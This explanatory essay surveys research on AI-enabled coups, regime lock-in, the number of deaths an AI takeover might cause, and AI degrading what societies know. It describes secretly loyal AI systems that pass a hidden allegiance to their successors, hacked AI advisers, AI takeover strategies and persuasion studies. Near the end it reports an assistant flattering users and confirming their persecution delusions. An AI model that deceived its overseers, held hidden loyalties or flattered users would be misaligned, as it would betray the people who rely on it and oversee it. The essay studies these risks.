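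Suppose a president wants tax audits of 50,000 people who gave money to the opposition. With human staff, hundreds of inspectors might notice what the names had in common, and any of them could expose the scheme by calling a newspaper. Barak imagines a data centre full of AI tax agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign, so the president would need only someone to enter the list.

Barak doubts that anyone should rely on AI to refuse wrongful orders as a decent official would. A human inspector talks to the neighbours and reads the news, but an AI system on a classified network has little information beyond its task, so it may not be able to tell a purge from a routine audit. Armies will also want systems that follow predictable rules in wartime, and Barak does not want AI to decide when to leak state secrets.

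Davidson and colleagues want AI to refuse orders that would help a coup, but they expect leaders to push for systems that obey them. A head of state who commands the army has a respectable reason to ask for obedient AI. Even AI that follows the law could be vulnerable, because a leader with better AI advisers could search for a legal loophole that human officers would never take seriously.

After a coup, machines can replace both striking workers and the allies who helped the new ruler take power. The ruler then no longer has to share the gains or listen to anyone's advice.

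### How a lead in AI becomes control of a state

Obedient AI is much less useful to a would-be dictator if his opponents have equally good AI. The danger is greatest when a few people have far better AI than everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers by 2030, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain does. They also cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company four months behind could then face a rival whose AI is years ahead.

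Access to the newest models could also narrow inside the leading company. Today hundreds of researchers need those models to do their work. If AI does the research, the company can restrict them to a few executives and cite security. Outsiders might not know how capable the models are.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Participants pointed out that releasing such a model would help competitors and use up scarce chips. Those who disagreed often said that companies need revenue and investors too badly to withhold their best products.

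One participant in a study by Field and colleagues feared that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. The study's abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, but in the detailed results it appears in only 6 of the 25 transcripts. The worry that automated research would amplify every other risk appears in 18, and the fear that people and institutions would fail to keep up appears in 17. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, so these numbers do not show how common the views are among AI researchers.

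A lead in AI could turn into control of a state in several ways. Davidson and colleagues describe four that use military AI and one that does not require it:

- **Flawed chain of command.** An army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and the robots obey.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which pass it on to the systems they design. Years later, the army's robots pass every test but answer to that one person.
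- **Hacking.** Someone with far better AI for cyberattacks seizes some of the army's machines and disables others. This is easier if a single AI developer designed most of them, because they may share the same flaws.
- **Secret build-up.** A company with automated factories designs and makes its own weapons, without any human workers who might report it.
- **Conventional coup or slow erosion.** A president uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution until nobody can stop him. Alternatively, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that the army relies on, so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded.

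A plotter could seize power by controlling only part of the army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that obey one person would remove this protection.

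Davidson and colleagues present these as scenarios rather than forecasts and make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. All of the scenarios require AI much better than what existed in early 2025, and the first three also require armies to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely. Secret loyalty has the weakest evidence. Researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. A system that pursued one person's interests flexibly for years would be much harder to build, and inspectors would also have better tools by then. The danger would be greatest if the company that built the system had much better AI than the inspectors had.

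### Why the regime might not end

Most reasons for thinking that dictatorships end come from history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines what brought down past governments and which of these causes could still do so after AGI arrives.

**Death and succession.** When a dictator dies, his successor may have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer, so most evidently lost power for other reasons.

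AGI could remove the succession problem even if it never cured ageing, because a ruler could leave power to AI that shares his goals and does not age. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin.

**Revolt.** Rebellions succeed either because the regime's own forces join in or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Loyal machines would do neither, and enough of them would make fighting hopeless. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI as capable as a human watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could perform roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. Watching one person around the clock would therefore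 cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, or roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost about 7% of that output, and a world with AGI would probably be much richer.

The regime might need far less surveillance than this. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it does not control. MacAskill points out that it might not have to watch people at all if it could choose what the next generation wants. Most new minds would probably be AI, designed to approve of their ruler, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too.

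**Foreign rivals.** Foreign countries can end a regime by defeating it in war, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. They can also weaken a regime by being better places to live. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither pressure. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world.

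Inventions have also upset old orders, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would end once civilisation had invented everything important. They might end earlier, because a regime that already controlled nearly all the AI and weapons could probably absorb any new invention before its opponents could use it.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

A regime that no one can overthrow could still change from within. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could also prevent this kind of change, because a computer can store both a ruler's instructions and a mind that understands them and can apply them to new cases.

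Stored data can decay, but keeping several copies solves most of that problem. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted before the next check, and the system accepts the version that most copies share. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would keep them in different parts of the world, where one earthquake could not destroy them all.

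Even if an AI system is stored perfectly, its goals can change as it learns, as people's do. The regime would therefore keep an original version and restart it whenever the regime needed a judgement. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Other AI systems would test the working ones in simulated crises and reset any that had become less loyal. If an argument repeatedly made loyal systems doubt, the regime could ban it.

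Finnveden and colleagues regard the points about storing information and holding off rivals as solid, but they are less sure that an AI's goals would stay stable, because they cannot identify and exclude every way those goals might drift. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up on progress. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years. These claims are about what would be possible if someone with enough power wanted it, not what will probably happen.

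### What could still bring it down

Rival states are the best reason to doubt that such a regime would last. If several countries or companies have similar AI, they can watch one another and resist a coup that spreads beyond the country where it began. But a dictator who controls only one country might still be safe there. MacAskill thinks defence could become so much easier than attack that borders become fixed, and then a neighbouring democracy could not free the dictator's subjects by force. Rivals could also sign treaties, enforced by AI, never to interfere with one another. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent, without a war, by taking unclaimed resources in the solar system.

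Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also spread power. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If a leading model costs $1 billion today, then at constant computing prices a competitor could match it for about $110 million in two years, by which time a new leading model would cost over $6 billion. Cheaper models that lag by two years are a check on power if the delay makes little difference, but they offer much less protection if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months is decisive. Even someone with a perfect copy of the ruling group's model would have far fewer chips to run it on.

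A ruler might also change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could think hard about his values or later give up power, but expects less moral progress from someone who never has to answer an opponent. Future technology might let a zealot alter his own mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

A regime could also fall by chance. If the risk is a constant 1 in 1,000 each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. To last indefinitely, it has to keep lowering the risk. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to become secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, it would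 have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods.

The argument for permanence depends on whether a regime can keep finding and removing its own weaknesses. Among threats from outsiders, Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided one would survive. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in as a weak point in his "most important century" series and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year.

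### Three kinds of ruler

Imagine three people, each of whom gains permanent control of the world.

The first dictator is benevolent. She ends poverty, protects free speech and asks a wide range of people what to do with the galaxies. Life could be wonderful, but nobody could make her correct a serious mistake. MacAskill also notes that any dictatorship loses the gains that people with different moral views could make by trading with one another.

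The second ruler is indifferent. He wants palaces, admiration and a very long life. He lets everyone else live comfortably because doing so takes very little of his resources and he prefers a peaceful planet. People would live much as they would under mildly friendly AI rule, and humanity would achieve very little of what it could have.

The third ruler enjoys cruelty. MacAskill suggests that such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. Technology that can prolong life could be used to keep the victims from dying.

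The expected value of these three futures depends heavily on who is likely to seize power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, extinction 0, and the three futures 60, 5 and −100. If the chances of each ruler are 30%, 60% and 10%, the expected value is 18 + 3 − 10, or 11. If the cruel ruler's chance rises to 25% and the benevolent one's falls to 15%, the expected value is −13, which is worse than extinction.

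MacAskill expects people who fight their way to the top to be more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. That is plausible for someone who has to betray friends and purge rivals, as past dictators did, but AI might let a different sort of person take power. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the head of a government AI project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. He declares himself head of state only when the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. He might not be a sadist, but his readiness to overrule everyone else suggests he would respond badly to disagreement later.

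### Is human takeover worse than AI takeover?

It is natural to prefer a human dictator to an AI one. Even a selfish person usually wants friends, music, jokes and children, and would probably use some of his wealth to create more of what people value. AI systems with unintended goals might pursue none of this and have no reason to keep people alive. A human ruler might also come to regret his actions.

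One argument that rule by a small group could be worse than an AI takeover is that people can be cruel. Vengefulness and pleasure in humiliating others are part of human nature, and an AI with strange goals has no obvious reason to share them. An AI that developers had trained to be considerate might remain somewhat considerate even after taking power, and so treat people better than a vengeful ruler would. An AI that obeyed such a ruler would carry out his worst wishes without objecting. However, an AI that learns from human writing could also learn cruelty from it.

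MacAskill suspects that most readers will judge a civilisation run by AI to be worse than one run by people, but argues that human-run futures also differ enormously in value. He uses this point against people who want to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future, yet say that nobody can predict how to improve it. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, he argues, so preventing takeover helps in the long run only if their civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone willing to make that judgement should also be willing to judge between different human regimes. Barak does not say whether rule by AI or by a small unelected group would be worse, but says that neither future would be good even if everyone were well off.

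Whether a takeover by people would be better than a takeover by AI depends on which people would seize power and what the AI systems would want, and there is hardly any evidence about either. The worst human rulers are probably worse than an AI that ignores people, but an AI that kills everyone is worse than most dictators. It seems reasonable to expect a human takeover to be better on average if the person who seizes power is fairly ordinary, and to be much less confident of this otherwise.

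A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup also makes an AI takeover easier, because they have to trust AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI secretly has its own goals, the person will have seized power for the AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that a coup could succeed for a while before the AI systems took over. The commenter adds that if the AI instead hands power back to the person who asked for it, alignment seems to be working. That would be encouraging, but it would also make the new ruler harder to remove.

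## AI takeovers that leave people alive

People would lose control of the world in an AI takeover, but they would not necessarily die. Mass death is also possible without a takeover, for example if an AI system killed a billion people with a virus but failed to seize power. Researchers who consider takeover a serious danger disagree widely about how many people it would kill.

### Why an AI might kill people

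In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would kill everyone, partly for resources. Living things contain energy that it could use. Even if it left them alone, it would surround the sun with solar collectors, and the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove potential rivals, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

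Soares doesn't expect trade to save us, since a capable enough AI could turn our atoms into a better trading partner. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars were invented, and that the remaining ones are around because some people like them.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied under the post that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but that the chance is more like 50% than 99%. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AI systems. A head start of a few days would barely benefit AI systems as a group, but it could decide which side wins a war, so neither side could risk slowing down to protect people. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people because it could not otherwise be sure of defeating them. Or an AI might use the Earth in a way that people could not survive, such as turning it into a giant data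 centre.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, disputed the argument that an AI would need to kill people to stop them building a competitor. He thinks it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive.

People might still die in the takeover itself. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the comments below it, noting that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots needs neither. Greenblatt answered that mass killing early on would provoke a strong response, while an AI that waited could keep gaining power quietly. By the time it could survive such a response, he argued,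 it would have little to gain from killing.

That argument is fairly persuasive for a single patient AI, but less so for several rogue systems that each fear another will move first. They would make riskier takeover attempts, some of which could fail after killing millions. One commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war to weaken humanity. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people.

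### What it would cost to spare people

After a takeover, the greatest danger to people might be industrial growth. Factories spreading across the planet at full speed could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, killing people as a side effect.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources during the delay because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually obtain. It would lose more by preserving the Earth than by moving people into shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might use only a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might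 therefore keep them alive while wrecking the Earth.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist, and avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence might not spare humanity even if doing so took very few of its resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. But billionaires do give money to causes they care about, and humanity is a more conspicuous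 cause than one stranger asking for cash.

A better objection, from a commenter on Greenblatt's post, is that a billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth is four galaxies. If peaches and apples cost the same, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could sincerely prefer a universe with people in it and still prefer four more galaxies to people.

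Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much it could do with them. Many humans care in this way, and he says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter thought it was bonkers to expect this from a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored such large quantities would be bad at many other things. That seems too strong, since a mind can follow a rule against killing people for their property and still reason correctly about large quantities. But nobody knows whether an AI would keep such a rule once it could get away with breaking it.

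### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the *Transcript* of a session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares this to writing an old operating system that occasionally behaves like Windows 11, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

Christiano thinks this is far too confident, because an AI's preferences will probably be messy and there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses probably wouldn't let it die out if they could save it safely and with almost no effort, and that an AI might treat us the same way.

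Critics reply that humans are a single example, and that minds with a different origin may want very different things. One critic asked Greenblatt why, if a little kindness appears so easily, developers couldn't amplify it and solve alignment. A possible answer is that a weak concern for people might stop an AI from killing them but not from taking power. Developers might also find it much harder to strengthen the concern without distorting it.

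Even an AI that cares only weakly about people could distort them. It could care about something resembling people and replace us with an improved imitation, which Soares would count as killing us. In another exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them to suit its preferences.

### Trade with distant parties

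An AI that cared nothing for people might spare them because someone else might reward it for doing so. It might later meet aliens who value human survival and would reward it for sparing people. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control, perhaps elsewhere in the universe, could also create simulated AI systems that falsely believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that had just taken over could not be sure it was not in such a simulation. This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

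Soares accepts that an AI might store our brain scans and sell them to aliens, but says this isn't what people have in mind when they hope it will leave us alone. A commenter on Greenblatt's post adds that some buyers might want a free humanity with its own star system, while others might want a pristine frozen copy or a pleasant zoo. Stored scans would suit most of these buyers, so the AI might have no reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime. This seriously weakens trade as a reason to expect ordinary survival, and the whole argument depends on guesses about civilisations that nobody has observed.

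### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, the expected share of people alive at the time who would die is about 50%, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. The first figure is an average over many possible outcomes, including many in which almost everyone dies or almost everyone lives, so it does not mean that a takeover would probably kill half of humanity.

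He uses "extinction" to mean that every human dies because of the takeover and within 300 years of it. He later explained that he expected most of the deaths within a few years. He counts changes to people's minds as death if they would consider the changes as bad as dying, but he doesn't count uploading if they consent or would accept it after reflection.

He gets to these figures by considering three causes of death:

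- **Industrial growth.** He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motivation is enough. It might not be enough if the AI is impatient, is racing other AI systems, or never gets around to it. Multiplying the two gives roughly 70%. He then allows for AI that cares much more, or doesn't want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction.
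- **A wish to kill or transform people.** An AI might pick up strange preferences about humans because they featured so heavily in its training. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the fighting and any failed attempts to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

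Together, the three causes give an extinction risk of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on his 85% estimate. A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that AI would care even a little at no higher than 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 15% and keep his other numbers, industrial growth kills a large fraction of people in about 87% of takeovers instead of 25%.

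Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a one in three chance that it kills everyone. He later revised the first figure to 20%. In a comment on his own post, he became less optimistic again and put the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%. His estimates are useful for showing which assumptions matter, and they give good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain either way, though they are not measurements.

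### Is most of the value lost if people live well?

If a future is judged by how much of all attainable value it achieves, humanity loses nearly everything in a takeover even if everyone survives and lives comfortably. Suppose value is proportional to resources, the best feasible future is worth 100, and people keep four galaxies out of 4 billion. Their future is worth 0.0000001, while extinction is worth 0. Someone with this view would care enormously about preventing takeover but very little about whether a takeover kills people.

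Soares comes close to this position. He says he hasn't thought much about whether people would survive in some corner of the universe, because he focuses mostly on making the universe as a whole wonderful. Shulman replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He added that telling them they will almost certainly die, if that is false, would be like climate activists saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares doubts that most people would keep these priorities after reflection.

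In one of Nesov's examples, a very stingy AI lets everyone die, keeps our genetic data and the contents of the internet, and recreates humanity later, when people are no longer in the way. Humanity would then have as large a future as if the AI had spared us. Someone who counts all attainable value might see little difference, but for someone who puts living people first, this would be about as bad as extinction.

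Nesov thinks survivors would have too few resources to ever grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems in charge, and that in the very distant future their small share would start to run out. But to most people alive today, a long and pleasant life with those limits would sound much better than dying.

Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, moderate disagreements about fatalities shouldn't change what people do. That is right if one counts all attainable value, but not always if living people take priority. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that if only existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because they will all die without much better medicine.

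Whether delaying superintelligence saves lives on balance can depend on how many people a takeover would kill. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, and that superintelligence would otherwise prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves 80 million lives in expectation if a takeover kills everyone, but only 40 million if it kills half, which is fewer than the 60 million lost by waiting. The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death strongly favors speed, and the calculation ignores future generations and the loss of self-government.

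### If the AI's own lives have value

The calculation so far has treated everything the AI systems do with the other galaxies as worthless, which may be wrong if AI systems can have good lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". For instance, a digital mind might get far more happiness from a unit of electricity than a person could. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a possible compromise in which digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans get a small share. Because digital minds would produce so much, both groups could be better off than in a world without them.

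This division is almost the same as the one in Nesov's scenario, but the compromise assumes that the digital minds benefit from what they receive and that people can accept or refuse the terms. After a takeover, people would have no say, and the AI systems might feel nothing.

For someone who counts all attainable value, the AI systems' experiences could matter more than human survival. If the best feasible future is worth 100, a future in which AI systems use the galaxies a fifth as well is worth about 20, even if every human dies. The future is worth about 0 if the systems experience nothing and produce nothing else of value, and it could be worth far less than 0 if they create vast numbers of suffering minds. These differences matter little to someone who puts living people first, unless some of the AI systems already running count among the living.

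There is some reason to expect the future after an AI takeover to have low value. An AI that seized power would design later minds to serve its goals, and unless those goals included good lives, any happiness would be accidental. Greenblatt also expects a takeover to make the future much less good, but that could mean anything from a fairly valuable civilisation to a terrible one, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system feels anything.

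## Societies that can no longer tell what is true

People could keep control of AI and hold free elections, yet still make terrible decisions because they no longer know what is going on. Degraded epistemics is a lasting decline in a society's ability to find and correct its own errors. The presence of false claims is not enough to count, since every society has them.

Suppose that 100 new false beliefs take hold in a country each year, and that people give up a fifth of their existing false beliefs each year. The total settles at about 500, and a false belief lasts five years on average. If liars cause twice as many false beliefs to take hold each year, the total doubles to 1,000, but the average duration is still five years. If people instead give up false beliefs at half the rate, the total also doubles, and the average duration rises to ten years. If people stop giving up false beliefs,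 every false belief is permanent.

Correcting an error usually takes many people. When a city's tap water contains lead, a doctor notices sick children, a chemist tests the water, a newspaper prints the results, residents believe them, and the mayor replaces the pipes. AI could break this chain in at least four ways. The water company could use AI to talk residents out of their worries. Residents could dismiss the real test results as AI-generated fakes. The city could rely on AI for so long that nobody knows how to check a water test. Or the mayor's AI adviser could assure him that he is handling the matter well.

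### Cheap persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on topics they had helped choose, and ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7 points.

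Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still fell 4 points short of it. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

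Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI changed behaviour as well as opinions, raising donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But its effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

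These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

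The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had few chances to mention basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded.

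The gap is probably smaller in the long run, because the researchers measured the 21 points right after the conversation. If that effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 3 points would remain. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance, although a broader index of three questions showed a small, statistically significant effect.

Persuasion that fades does only temporary damage unless someone can keep it up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. The AI could argue against any law that would limit persuasive AI, and voters who agreed would leave the companies free to continue. Competition is one check on this. In the basic income experiment, members of the covert group were more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using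 it. Their reluctance limits a company's influence only if they can switch to a chatbot with a different owner.

### Genuine evidence that nobody believes

AI-generated fakes can make it harder for a society to tell what is true, even if they fool no one. Suppose 10% of ministers take bribes, genuine videos expose a fifth of them, and nobody can tell fake videos from real ones. If only one minister in 1,000 is targeted by a fake, a viewer who sees a video of a minister taking a bribe should be about 96% sure that the minister is corrupt. If fakes become so easy to make that a fifth of all ministers are targeted, the viewer should be only about 17% sure. A corrupt minister can then call a genuine video a fake, and sensible people will think he is probably right.

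This problem could reinforce itself. Journalists and whistleblowers take risks to gather evidence because it has consequences, and fewer will do so if it stops having them. If genuine videos then expose only one in twenty corrupt ministers, a viewer who sees an incriminating video should be only about 12% sure that the minister is corrupt.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario set in 2040 that includes this danger, which it calls "epistemic insecurity". In this scenario, synthetic material is indistinguishable from authentic documents, the usual ways of checking public claims stop working, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a relative is real. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and there is a reasonable case that the problem would be temporary. People have always been able to write false sentences, so readers learned to ask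 who wrote them. They could learn to do the same with video if some newspapers, courts and laboratories keep a reputation for honesty. The loss would be much harder to reverse if people stopped trusting those institutions too.

### Leaving judgement to AI

Relying on an adviser who is usually right is reasonable, but someone still has to catch the mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had extracted from documents. When given an AI-written explanation, people worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. When given the relevant passage from the document, they judged about as well as people who had the full text. Publishing an AI's accuracy may not help much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people told the AI's accuracy revised their beliefs in response to its recommendations in much the same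 way as people who were not told.

Dependence on AI advice could become permanent even if the advice is excellent. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar build a mathematical model in which good decisions require both general knowledge, shared by a community, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. For example, a gardener needs to know how plants grow and what her soil is like. When she experiments, she learns about her soil and adds a little to what everyone knows about plants. If AI tells her exactly what to plant, she can stop experimenting. Her garden does well, but the community learns less. Because general knowledge makes experiments more informative, its decline gives everyone even less reason to experiment.

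If people's effort responds strongly enough to these incentives, the community can settle in either of two states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As the AI's advice gets more accurate, the community falls more easily into the state with none. Beyond some level of accuracy, that is the only state left, and general knowledge vanishes however much there was to begin with. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making its advice less accurate. Better ways of sharing what people discover always help.

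The evidence for this is partial. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, but concludes that collapse is not guaranteed. Programmers who get their answers from AI may know as much as before, even if they post less. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model never overlap, so grandparents cannot pass on what they know. The model's starkest result also assumes that all new knowledge comes from people. If AI can produce some as well, general knowledge shrinks but does not disappear, though people might have no way to check what the AI had discovered.

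Dependence could also entrench false beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies epistemic lock-in, in which a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched. An AI learns opinions from its users and repeats them to everyone, and users take this as independent confirmation. They become more confident, the AI learns from their confidence, and the cycle continues.

In their model, many users try to estimate some quantity, and each regularly receives new and unbiased evidence about it. A weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. The group locks in a false belief if

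(number of users) × (weight the AI gives each user) × (weight each user gives the AI) > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the result is 0.81, and the group finds the truth. Increasing both weights to 0.11 raises the result to 1.21, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer even though it keeps receiving good evidence.

These users never talk to one another and never realise that the AI has been learning from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human data, would work against lock-in. They also found that, in real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell abruptly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In other cases variety increased. Even a fall in variety is weak evidence of lock-in, because people also come to agree when they are learning the truth.

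### AI that tells people what they want to hear

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude gives some idea of how AI distorts beliefs in practice. The most common mechanism was flattery, and outright invention was rare. Users described a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the AI agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. In some of the worst conversations, the AI replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Most of the users who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

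About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When bad advice stops a program from running, the user finds out within minutes, but a user whose AI wrongly calls her husband a narcissist may never learn that it was wrong.

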